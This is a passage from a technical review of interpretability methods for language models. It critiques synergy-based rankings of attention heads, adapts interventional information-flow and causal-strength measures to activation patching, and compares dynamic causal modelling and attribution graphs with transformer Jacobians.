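Another limitation is considering only pairs of heads, since three or more together may carry information that no pair does. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a different measure to test triples of heads in the early layers of three models, and found redundancy in every one. This is consistent with the redundancy of early layers, but it doesn't show what larger groups do in the middle layers.

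The choice of redundancy measure may be the most serious problem. The methods section of the core study gives Williams and Beer's original measure, while Riedl and Rosas, the second of whom worked on both papers, describe the study as using MMI. Zhang and colleagues also use MMI, and their equations give the following results for two heads that are each on or off with equal probability:

| How the two heads behave | Total information from one step to the next | Redundancy that remains redundancy | Synergy that remains synergy |
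|---|---|---|---|
| Both are always in the same state, which persists | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Each is random, but whether they match persists | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each keeps its own state, independently of the other | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The heads in the last row are independent, yet they have the highest synergy. This happens for the same reason as in the example of the two recorded tosses, where MMI wrongly counted equal amounts of information as shared information. Some of the other 14 parts are negative, so the total is still 2 bits. In general, the synergy score of two independent heads is twice the information that the less persistent head carries about its own next state.

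A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic because its norm persists from token to token and is unrelated to the norms of other heads. Until someone checks whether this is true of the middle layers, the ranking is weak evidence that heads there combine information.

### What the interventions add

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the highly ranked heads matter by removing heads (or experts) in order, from most to least synergistic, and comparing the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model on the same text. In all four models they tested, the probabilities changed more than when they removed heads in random order, which they did five times.

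Adding random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, more than adding noise to random heads did. Noise in the most redundant heads reduced it the least.

Finally, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems with reinforcement learning, updating only half of its heads. They did five runs each with the most synergistic half, the most redundant half and a random half. Training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half, where the standard deviation measures how much repeated runs differed. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions showed no significant difference between the three. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which any part of the model can support, but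 they did not test this.

Riedl and Rosas describe the core as "causally necessary" for capabilities that require integration. The interventions show that the chosen heads matter, but not that their synergy is the reason.

### Could layer depth explain the results?

Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, and most of the redundant ones are near the first and last layers. Comparing the two groups therefore largely compares layers. Comparing either group with randomly selected heads doesn't control for layer, because a random selection includes heads from every layer. The middle layers might be more important for mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy.

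Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this alternative. When they skipped whole layers without selecting them by synergy, skipping the middle ones tended to disturb later computation most. But depth alone doesn't obviously predict the results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies in which models lost little when researchers removed middle layers, and others in which early layers contributed more than middle ones.

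The untrained networks and Pythia checkpoints don't settle the matter, because layers take on different roles during training whether or not synergy is involved. Zhang and colleagues come closer, because they excluded the first and last layers when removing heads and still found that removing the most synergistic heads first reduced accuracy more than removing the most redundant first. But the remaining layers differ in depth, and they didn't match the randomly chosen comparison heads by layer.

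A better control would remove a random head from the same layer for each synergistic head on the list. If removing the synergistic heads still did more damage, depth could not be the reason. Neither study describes such a control, so depth remains a plausible explanation for much of the difference. The reinforcement learning experiment needs the same control.

### Synergy by intervention

Researchers can also look for joint effects by intervening on a model's inputs. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that answer questions about images. It compares each head's output under four conditions: both inputs intact, only the image replaced with noise, only the text replaced with noise, and both replaced. The synergy score is the total change minus the separate contributions of image and text. The same four-way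 comparison gives the interaction effect in patching.

Qin and colleagues say that the score isn't a true measure of synergy and can be negative, and they don't mainly use it to classify heads. They call a head a "synergy head" if it draws on both image and text without relying much more on one than the other. They found that the balance between the two shifts in these heads when a model describes something that isn't in the image, and that correcting the balance reduces such errors. The result may be useful, but these heads are not necessarily the same kind that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues identify, so the two findings may not be comparable even though both use the word "synergy".

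### The case for the framework

Riedl and Rosas want to end this kind of confusion. They argue that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for language models, groups of AI agents and human-AI teams without a common definition, so nobody can compare or refute their claims. They propose that behaviour in any of these systems counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task.

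One example is a game in which ten AI agents each propose a number and learn only whether the total is too high or too low. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted a group's success by itself, but their interaction did. To succeed, groups needed to share a goal and divide the work. Measures that don't separate synergy from redundancy would not have shown this.

Riedl and Rosas anticipate the objection that simpler statistics, such as mutual information, need less data and computation. They argue that the decomposition clarifies what each of those statistics measures, even when the full version can't be computed, and they don't want it to replace them. They consider the full version intractable for six or more sources.

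The argument is more convincing for the vocabulary than for the numerical test. One of their tests for emergence is whether two components have positive synergy about their joint future. Under MMI, the two independent heads that each keep their own state would pass with 1 bit of synergy, although nothing about them is emergent.

Following their own guidelines would reveal the mistake. The guidelines recommend using a second redundancy measure from a different family and comparing the results with those from data in which each series is shuffled in blocks. Shuffling the series of two attention heads separately would preserve most of each head's memory but break the relationship between them. If the middle layers still showed high synergy after the shuffle, the score would reflect the memory of individual heads rather than information they carry jointly.

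## Can influence be measured in bits by intervening?

Transfer entropy and information decomposition give results in bits, but neither can reliably distinguish influence from common input. Patching can, but its results come in logits or percentages that are hard to compare across tasks. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) measures causal influence in bits by replacing the observed probabilities in the formula for mutual information with probabilities under intervention.

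Measuring influence by intervening has been compared to tracing a river's course with a dye that doesn't naturally occur in the water. A researcher sets one part of a system to random values that are unrelated to anything else in it. If another part then carries information about those values, the information must have come from the part the researcher set.

### Imposed values instead of observed ones

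Ay and Polani use Judea Pearl's notation, in which p(Y | x) describes Y when X happens to equal x, and p(Y | do(x)) describes Y when someone forces X to equal x. The interventional information flow from X to Y, while imposing a third variable Z, is the average over z and x of

D( p(Y | do(x), do(z)) ‖ Σ_x′ p(x′ | do(z)) p(Y | do(x′), do(z)) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is the sum of P log₂(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is 0 when P and Q are identical. The formula therefore measures how far the result of imposing a particular x is from the average result.

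Suppose two on-off units, X and Y, start in opposite states and copy each other at every step. Each alternates between 0 and 1, so its own past predicts it perfectly and the transfer entropy is 0 bits in both directions. To measure the flow from Y to X, a researcher fixes X's current value and sets Y to 0 or 1 with equal probability. X's next value always matches Y's imposed value, so the flow is 1 bit. If each unit instead ignored the other and inverted its own state, the recordings would be identical, but the flow would be 0 bits.

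In another of Ay and Polani's examples, X and Y both copy the same random bit. In one system, Z copies X. In the other, Z copies X only when X and Y match, and is random otherwise. Since X and Y always match, no recording can distinguish the systems. When the researcher imposes Y, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first system and 0.31 bits in the second, because imposing Y creates mismatches that never occur naturally.

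### A comparison on rule 54

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) compared the measures on a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that all update together by one rule. Under rule 54, a cell flips if either neighbour is on and otherwise keeps its state. This produces a repeating background crossed by moving patterns called gliders. The table shows the average influence of a cell's left neighbour on the cell's next state.

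| Measure | What it conditions on or imposes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent transfer entropy | The cell's last 16 states | 0.080 |
| Complete transfer entropy | The cell's last 16 states and its right neighbour | 0.193 |
| Complete transfer entropy, short history | The cell's last state and its right neighbour | 0.521 |
| Information flow | The same two values, imposed | 0.523 |

Under the rule, the left neighbour can change the outcome only when the right neighbour is off, so the flow would be exactly 0.5 bits if all combinations were equally common.

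Transfer entropy is much lower with a long history because the background repeats, so a cell's past almost completely predicts its next state. Transfer entropy is therefore close to zero in the background and high in the gliders. The flow is about equally strong in both because a background cell still depends on its neighbours, and forcing one of them to change would often change the cell.

Lizier and Prokopenko consider both results correct, because transfer entropy measures prediction and information flow measures the effect of changing the source. They advise first measuring information flow to establish the causes, then applying transfer entropy only to those causes to study how the system computes.

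Transfer entropy can be positive even where there is no influence. At some points in the automaton, transfer entropy from a cell two places away was positive, although the rule allows no influence over that distance in one step. The information flow was correctly zero. Calculating it required the rule itself, because the automaton never produces some of the necessary combinations of states.

When intervention is impossible, Lizier and Prokopenko suggest complete transfer entropy with a short history as the next best option. This would fail in a transformer, because transfer entropy conditioned on the full residual stream is always zero.

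### Cutting an arrow

In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) found a similar weakness in information flow. Suppose X copies a random bit Z, and an XOR gate receives both and outputs Y = X ⊕ Z, which is always 0. If the researcher imposes Z, X has only one possible value and the flow from X to Y is zero. But the connection from X matters, because without it the gate could not output 0 for both values of Z. The same problem would arise with the two alternating units if the researcher also imposed X's earlier values, because Y's current value copies one of them.

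Their alternative is to cut the arrow from X to Y and feed the open end an independent copy of X. The copy takes each value as often as X does, but is unrelated to everything else. Causal strength is the divergence between the original system and the cut one, averaged over the values of X and Z that occur together:

D( p(Y | x, z) ‖ Σ_x′ p(x′) p(Y | x′, z) )

Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with a vaccine that works less well for older people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. Causal strength measures how much this would change who gets infected.

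In the table, the observational measure is the information that the source gives about the target once the other variable is known.

| System | Observational | Information flow | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units copy each other | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two units invert themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR gate, X copies Z | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| XOR gate, X and Z copy a common source | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

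The last two rows have the same gate and the same recordings of X, Y and Z, but different flows. Janzing and colleagues object to this because how X gets its value should not affect the strength of the arrow leaving it. They also prove that causal strength is never lower than the observational measure and equals it when the causes are independent. The components of a transformer all depend on the same prompt, so the two measures can differ greatly.

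### From patching to information flow

Neither paper discusses language models, but Ferrando and colleagues write activation patching in the same do-notation, so the papers' definitions can be connected to it. The connection below is derived from the published definitions and is not a published result.

Ay and Polani's formula doesn't work unchanged. If the researcher imposes the prompt, each component has only one value and every flow is zero. If the researcher imposes only the component, the formula averages the output over all prompts, and opposite effects can cancel. The solution is to fix the prompt and draw the component's value independently, as Janzing and colleagues do:

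1. Choose a prompt and one component at one position.
2. Record the component's values on a reference set of prompts, and draw one of them, m.
3. Run the model on the chosen prompt, replacing the component's output with m. Keep the rest of the run unchanged, except for what the replacement itself changes downstream.
4. Record the next-token distribution, P_m.
5. Repeat for other values, average the distributions to get P̄, and calculate

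flow = average over m of D(P_m ‖ P̄)

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are ordinary patching. The independent draw in step 2 comes from Janzing and colleagues, and the formula in step 5 comes from Ay and Polani. The result is the average information one sampled next token would give about which value the researcher imposed.

Suppose a component has two equally likely values. With one, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9, and with the other, 0.1. It otherwise answers "no". The average probability of "yes" is 0.5, so the divergence for the first value is

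0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

The second value gives the same result by symmetry, so the flow is 0.53 bits. It would be 0 if both patches gave the same probability, and 1 bit if they gave probabilities of 1 and 0.

Causal strength needs only one more run, with the model unpatched. It is the divergence of that run's output distribution from P̄, averaged over prompts. It measures how much the component's actual value on each prompt affects the output, whereas flow measures how much the output varies across the component's possible values.

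Path patching applies the same procedure to a single connection by replacing only one component's contribution to another's input. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes this kind of intervention as straightforward in a transformer.

### What this adds to a single patch

Measuring flow in bits gives a common unit for comparing tasks with different answers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that manual searches for circuits mostly used variants of the logit difference, whereas it uses KL divergence. Values in bits can be compared only if they come from the same calculation. In the "yes" example, the KL divergence from one patched distribution to the other is 2.54 bits, nearly five times the flow.

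Flow also averages over many values, whereas the result of a single patch depends on which second prompt the researcher chose. The reference set makes this choice explicit, so other researchers can repeat or criticise it.

The method also avoids the problem that determinism caused for transfer entropy. The forward pass is deterministic, but it outputs exact probabilities for a finite set of tokens, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate the probabilities from samples, and the flow is always finite.

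However, flow has no sign. A head that raises the probability of the right name and one that lowers it can have the same flow, so researchers would still need the logit difference to distinguish a name mover from a negative name mover. Averaging the flow over prompts can also hide the dependence on context that noising and denoising reveal. If each input to a gate is on half the time, the flow from one input averages 0.5 bits for both an OR gate and an AND gate. Reporting the flow separately for each prompt would avoid this.

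### Which values to impose

The result depends heavily on how often each value occurs in the reference set. If the component in the "yes" example has the first value on 99% of prompts and the second on 1%, the flow falls from 0.53 to 0.025 bits, although each patch has the same effect as before. Almost all the remaining flow comes from the rare value, whose distribution is 2.44 bits from the average, compared with 0.0005 bits for the common value. Researchers should therefore report the individual divergences as well as their average, especially when looking for rare behaviour.

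An alternative is channel capacity, the largest flow that any choice of frequencies could produce. It is 0.53 bits in both versions of the example. Janzing and colleagues call this potential influence and prefer to use the actual frequencies, because capacity also counts values that rarely or never occur. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) instead impose maximum-entropy random inputs on each layer of a network. In a language model, this could produce many activations that no prompt would.

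Ay raised a broader doubt in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) about how far a measure based on interventions describes information flow in the undisturbed system. The paper proposes a measure that doesn't disturb the system, but analyses that measure only for simple networks with several inputs and one output.

### Joint effects

Interventional measures still have trouble with joint influence. James and colleagues conjectured that Ay and Polani's measure has the same fault as transfer entropy, and their example with three series, in which the result is the XOR of two coin tosses, supports the conjecture. The flow from each toss to the result is 0 bits when the researcher imposes only that toss, and 1 bit when the researcher also imposes the other.

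Redundancy also remains a problem. Suppose three heads always agree, their two possible values are equally common, and the output is their majority vote. Cutting the arrow from one head changes nothing, so its causal strength is 0. The strength is 0.42 bits for two arrows cut together and 1 bit for all three. Measuring one component at a time would miss these heads, just as ordinary patching does.

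When researchers cut several arrows, they must also decide whether the replacement values should all come from the same prompt. Janzing and colleagues draw each arrow's replacement independently. In their XOR example, the two inputs always match, so replacements drawn together would match too, and cutting both arrows would have no effect. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) instead replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from one other prompt and measures the KL divergence from the full model. Using a single prompt seems safer in a transformer, since independent replacements would combine pieces of many unrelated texts, but it can miss influences that appear only when the replacement values don't match each other.

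*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) applies information decomposition to interventions. It defines the causal power of a group of inputs as the largest change in the average output that setting them can cause. For an OR gate with two inputs, each on with probability p, this power is 1 − p redundant and p synergistic. If the inputs are mostly off, turning on either one usually changes the output, but if they are mostly on, changing the output usually requires turning both off.

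Jansma also added words to openings such as "this movie is" and tested how they affected a language model that scores the sentiment of sentences. Adding "not bad" produced strong positive synergy, while the effect of "really bad" came mostly from "bad" alone. The sources were words instead of components, and the effects were in logits instead of bits. Jansma puts the decomposition's practical limit at about five variables, so applying it to attention heads would be difficult.

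### When the target is another component

The flow is finite when the target is the next token, but not necessarily when it is another head. A head's output is a continuous vector with no noise, so even a slight difference between outputs identifies the imposed value. As with the mutual information between whole layers, the measured flow then depends only on how many values the researcher uses, and it grows without limit as they add more.

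Adding noise makes the flow finite. *GIF* (2026) calculates information in language models using a linear channel with added Gaussian noise. But the measured flow depends on the amount of noise. If a target copies a Gaussian source with variance 1, the flow is 0.5 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) makes the choice of noise less arbitrary by basing it on the network's prediction error. An attention head has no equivalent error because there is no correct output to compare its output with.

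*Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio* (Liang, 2015) avoids noise by defining flow as the change in one variable's entropy due to another. Liang proves that this flow is zero whenever the first variable's equation doesn't contain the second, even in deterministic systems. But the general formula requires probability densities for the system's state, which would be very hard to estimate for a residual stream with hundreds of dimensions.

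### Cost and the closest existing experiments

Measuring the flow from all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, with 100 values per head on each of 100 prompts, would take 1.44 million forward passes. Patching each head once per prompt would take 14,400. Drawing fewer values takes less compute but tends to underestimate the flow. In the "yes" example, two random draws would match half the time and give an estimated flow of zero.

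Gradients might provide a shortcut for measuring influence. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that the output's local sensitivity to a direction in activation space predicts how much moving along that direction changes the next-token distribution. The paper calls this sensitivity "capacity", which is different from channel capacity. Like attribution patching, any such approximation would probably be least accurate where the model is most nonlinear.

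No published study appears to have calculated this flow for a language model's components, though several come close. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) used Ay and Polani's measure to explain image classifiers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares a language model's next-token distributions with and without an intervention using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the flow for two equally likely values. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) transfers activations from one model to another but leaves the capacity of that channel as an open question.

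Other researchers intervene on reasoning steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes one step and measures the KL shift at later ones. *Thought Anchors* (2025) has the model rewrite a sentence of its reasoning many times, then compares the resulting distribution of final answers with the distribution when the original sentence is kept. This second measure is closer to causal strength than to information flow, because it compares the original sentence with an average over replacements.

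The closest experiment is in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026). They had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve maths word problems with and without written reasoning. They took each head's output at every reasoning token and patched these outputs, one at a time, into the run without reasoning, at the point where the model gives its answer. This imposes many values of the same head on the same run, as the flow calculation requires. They compared each patched output distribution with the one from the run with reasoning. Comparing each head's patched distributions with their average instead would give the flow without more forward passes.

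The patching took about 30 seconds per token of reasoning on one graphics card, or about 50 minutes for 100 tokens. Patching selected heads together shifted the model towards the answers it gave with reasoning, but patching single heads didn't meaningfully do so. Measuring the flow one head at a time would therefore probably miss much of the influence here too.

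## Is a fitted causal model useful when the weights are already known?

Interventional information flow measures one connection at a time, whereas dynamic causal modelling (DCM) fits a model of a whole circuit. The researcher writes equations for how brain regions influence one another, simulates the recordings these equations would produce, and adjusts the connection strengths until the simulation resembles the real recordings. *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003) introduced the method. Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues call it the predominant way to infer effective connectivity from brain imaging in *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (2019). A transformer's weights already supply exact equations, so fitting a model seems unnecessary at first.

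### A model of two regions

The standard equation for functional MRI is

dx/dt = (A + Σ_j u_j B(j)) x + C u

Here x lists the activity of each region, and u lists the experimental conditions, such as a stimulus or a task, which are on (1) or off (0). Matrix A holds the baseline connections between regions, matrix B(j) holds the change that condition j makes to each connection, and matrix C holds how strongly each condition directly drives each region. Their entries are rates in hertz. Every region also inhibits itself, so its activity decays without input.

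Suppose a stimulus drives region 1 with strength 1, region 1 excites region 2 with strength 0.2, and each region inhibits itself with strength 0.5. While the stimulus lasts, region 1 settles at 1/0.5 = 2 and region 2 at (0.2 × 2)/0.5 = 0.8. When the person also performs a task, region 2 settles at 2.0 instead. At least three different changes could explain this:

| Effect of the task | Region 2, stimulus only | Region 2, stimulus and task | Region 2, task only | Region 2's time constant during the task |
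|---|---|---|---|---|
| The connection from region 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.5 (B) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 seconds |
| The task drives region 2 directly, with strength 0.6 (C) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2 seconds |
| Region 2's self-inhibition falls from 0.5 to 0.2 (B) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 5 seconds |

Trials with the task but no stimulus would identify direct drive. The other two explanations can be told apart only by how fast region 2 responds, which a brain scanner records poorly. DCM therefore adds an observation model, a second set of equations that converts neural activity into blood flow, then blood oxygen, then the scanner's noisy signal. Novelli and colleagues compare this to working out the delay between lightning and thunder.

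The researcher gives each connection strength a prior distribution, fits each rival model to the same recordings, and compares their evidence, which is the probability of the recordings under each model. The exact value is intractable, so DCM uses an approximation called free energy:

log evidence ≈ accuracy − complexity

Accuracy measures how well the model predicts the recordings, and complexity measures how far its estimates had to move from their priors to achieve that fit. Jafarian, Zeidman and colleagues (2019), in *Structure Learning in Coupled Dynamical Systems and Dynamic Causal Modelling*, give the usual convention that a difference of 3 in log evidence is strong. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, a difference of 3 gives the better one a probability of 95%.

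### Criticisms of model comparison

In their *Response to commentaries on our paper* (2013), Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues defended their critique of DCM from the year before. They had objected that the number of possible models explodes, that the selection procedure may not be valid, and that the result is hard to validate.

An example from Zeidman and colleagues illustrates the first objection. They model four regions of the frontal lobes under three conditions, with 12 possible connections between the regions. Each connection can be absent, or present with any combination of the three conditions changing it, which makes nine options. That allows 9¹², or about 280 billion, different models.

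DCM's developers addressed this point before the critique appeared. *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* advises researchers to compare only models that are plausible given what they already know, since no model is literally true. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* compared 48 models and found that the same one ranked first on data from two separate days, although its connection strengths were less reproducible.

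Later methods made larger searches practical. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, fit only the largest model and use that fit to approximate the evidence for every smaller one. With enough computing power, researchers can also fit every model separately, as *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* did for 65,536 models in each of ten cases. But choosing a single best model from many can be fragile. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, instead compare families, such as all models with serial processing against all models with parallel processing.

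Even with these methods, the model selection itself may be unsound. The fitting procedure can stop at a local optimum, a problem Medrano, Friston and Zeidman (2024) acknowledge for the more detailed neural models in *Dynamic Causal Models of Time-Varying Connectivity*. *Empirical Bayes for Group (DCM) Studies* presents a method intended to reduce this problem by using results from the whole group to guide each person's fit. Model comparison can also select the wrong model. *There's no such thing as a 'true' model* reports that, in simulations where a task changed only a few connections, the winning model could have more changes than the one that generated the data.

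A model can win a comparison and still fit the data poorly. If two models are equally likely beforehand, log evidences of −100 and −103 give the better one a 95% probability. Log evidences of −1,000 and −1,003 give the same 95%, even though both of those models may fit the recordings very badly. In 2025, Steffen and Sibert found that a model that had consistently beaten its alternatives fitted some regions and some people poorly.

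Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied to the critique in a paper titled *Model selection and gobbledygook*. The neuroscientist Poldrack (2013) thought that the critics had explained many of the problems well and that "gobbledygook" described the reply better than the critique. Poldrack considered the theory mostly reasonable but was sceptical of its use with functional MRI, especially by people who run the software without understanding it.

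### The Jacobian of a transformer

Researchers who have a transformer's weights need no observation model, and they can calculate the equivalent of DCM's connection matrix instead of estimating it. Zeidman and colleagues note that DCM's matrix (A plus any active B terms) is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one region's activity changes in response to a small change in another, with the rest held fixed. Automatic differentiation gives the same kind of table for a transformer on any prompt, with layers in place of time. The transformer's Jacobian therefore directly measures effective connectivity.

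However, the Jacobian is reliable only for small changes around one prompt, as is attribution patching, which uses the same derivatives. It is also too large for a person to read. Each head in GPT-2 Small writes a vector of 768 numbers, so describing how one head's output influences another's at the same token takes about 590,000 derivatives. Describing all 9,504 permitted pairs of heads would take 5.6 billion for one token of one prompt. Researchers lack a model that is small enough for people to understand but still predicts the effects of interventions.

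### Attribution graphs

The AI company Anthropic has developed the most prominent method for building such models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a language model's MLPs with a more readable substitute, then draw an attribution graph of how the substitute produces one particular token. They construct the graph in five steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLPs using features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
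2. Run the original model on the chosen prompt, and freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at their values from that run.
3. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's imitation.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on every later one.
5. Remove the features and connections that contribute least to the answer. The default setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

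Freezing attention and normalisation makes the interactions between features linear. The effect of feature s on feature t is then

edge = (activation of s) × (what s writes · J · what t reads)

where J is the Jacobian of the frozen network between the two features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same factors to trace how a Gemma 3 model handles images and text together. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, which makes the graph an exact account of the substitute on that prompt.

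The model completes one of the prompts, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words of the name. For example, features for "Digital" activate features that promote an acronym with a D in the right place, and these activate features that promote "DAG".

### Error terms and frozen attention

The substitute's error terms guarantee that it reproduces the original model's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that it works in the same way. It would match even if its transcoders always output zero, since the error terms would contain the MLPs' entire output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

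In a harder test without the error terms, the best substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues also measure a replacement score, the share of influence in a graph that passes through features instead of error terms. For one prompt, the score was 0.61, compared with 0.37 when each transcoder feature could write to only one layer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source version of the method, reports scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B.

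A high replacement score doesn't mean that the substitute can replace the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the score as a measure of reconstruction, and recommends also running the whole substitute and comparing its output probabilities with the original's. The substitute should also respond to interventions as the original does. Many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", according to the paper's subtitle, so they may improve on the model's own neurons less than they appear to.

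Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. The reason is presumably an induction head, which attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

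### Checking the graphs by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the output from 95 to 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9, while the path for approximate size stayed mostly intact. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6, but the output was 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the approximate size but didn't predict the exact answer in the second case.

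The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Making the same change to the original and the substitute produced effects one layer later that pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

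The case studies were easier to pass because the interventions were usually made at whichever layer gave the largest effect, and because attention was kept frozen during them, as it was in the graph. The results therefore support the graph's account of what happens once the attention patterns are set. In an ordinary run, changing a feature could also change the attention patterns, and the effect might be quite different.

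### Connections that depend on the input

DCM's B matrices let a task strengthen or weaken a connection, and attention does something similar in a transformer. One feature can reach another directly along the residual stream, with the same weight on every prompt, or through attention heads, in proportion to how much each head attends from one position to the other. Counting only routes through at most one head, and leaving out normalisation,

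weight from s to t = V + Σ_h α_h V_h

where V is the direct weight, α_h is head h's attention weight and V_h is the fixed weight of the route through that head. This has the same form as A + Σ u_j B(j), a parallel that follows from the two sets of equations but doesn't appear to have been published. The difference is that an experimenter chooses u, while the model computes α from the prompt. Attribution graphs already include connections that depend on the input, but they don't explain what sets them.

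A later version of DCM lets the activity of one region change the connection between two others, which is closer to what attention does. Attention would still be hard to explain with this approach, because a head's attention score depends on pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues suggest analysing these pairs but warn that their number grows quadratically.

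A more useful idea from DCM may be to fit one model to several conditions, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features are inactive on a question about Michael Jordan, so by default they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". A single model of both prompts would have to include them.

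In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead fit one circuit to a whole task. They record activations on many prompts and predict each component's activation from those of earlier components, using a regression that sets weak connections to zero. On benchmark circuits, the method was about as accurate as methods based on intervention and took far less computation. They intend the circuit to show which components depend on which, not the causal effect of each connection. The circuit has the same connections for every prompt, like a DCM with an A matrix and no B. Adding a few connections that vary by prompt type would show what stays the same across a task and what differs.

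### Would model evidence choose better explanations?

Model evidence does not transfer well from DCM to transformers. It depends on the probability of the data under each model, and in DCM that probability comes largely from measurement noise. Transformer activations have no measurement noise. As Yin and colleagues note for their regression, the residual is the error of a linear approximation. A researcher could treat this error as noise, but the strength of the evidence would then depend on how they modelled it.

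Another problem is that researchers can run a language model on as many prompts as they like, so the evidence will eventually favour a more complicated fitted model even if its predictions are only trivially better. Suppose a large fitted model predicts each observation better than a small one by 0.01 units of log probability, but has 1,000 more parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation to the evidence, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. With 100,000 observations, the large model gains 1,000 from better predictions but has an extra penalty of about 5,800, so the small model scores higher. With a million observations, the gain is 10,000 and the extra penalty is about 6,900, so the large model scores higher. Since the equations that produced the activations are already known, the choice is how much accuracy to give up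 for a model that people can understand.

Comparing rivals is still worthwhile. Ameisen and colleagues do this for methods, testing their transcoders against simpler ones and against the model's own neurons. Researchers could do the same for explanations of a behaviour by writing down two or more rival graphs in advance and scoring each on interventions not used to build it. *Dynamic causal modeling and Granger causality* (2011) explains that model comparison requires the rivals to explain the same data. Graphs with different features should therefore predict something they share, such as the original model's output probabilities. Reporting each graph's size and absolute error would also show when even the best graph is poor.

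Two types of transcoder already give rival accounts of how a language model processes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders that write to one layer give a path of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activate one another in turn. Transcoders that write to many layers instead give features in layer 1 that act on later layers directly. These accounts could be tested by suppressing the Copenhagen features halfway along the path. The later features should weaken if the chain is real, but should be largely unaffected if the early features act on them directly.

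## What can brain stimulation and lesion studies add to patching?

Neuroscientists sometimes intervene on a brain by stimulating or disabling part of it. Their tools are much cruder than activation patching, but some of their experimental designs are more ambitious. A typical patching study changes one component, uses one replacement value and measures only the output. Neuroscientists have stimulated one site while recording everywhere else, disabled many sites together, and varied the strength of the stimulus.

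### Stimulating one site and recording everywhere

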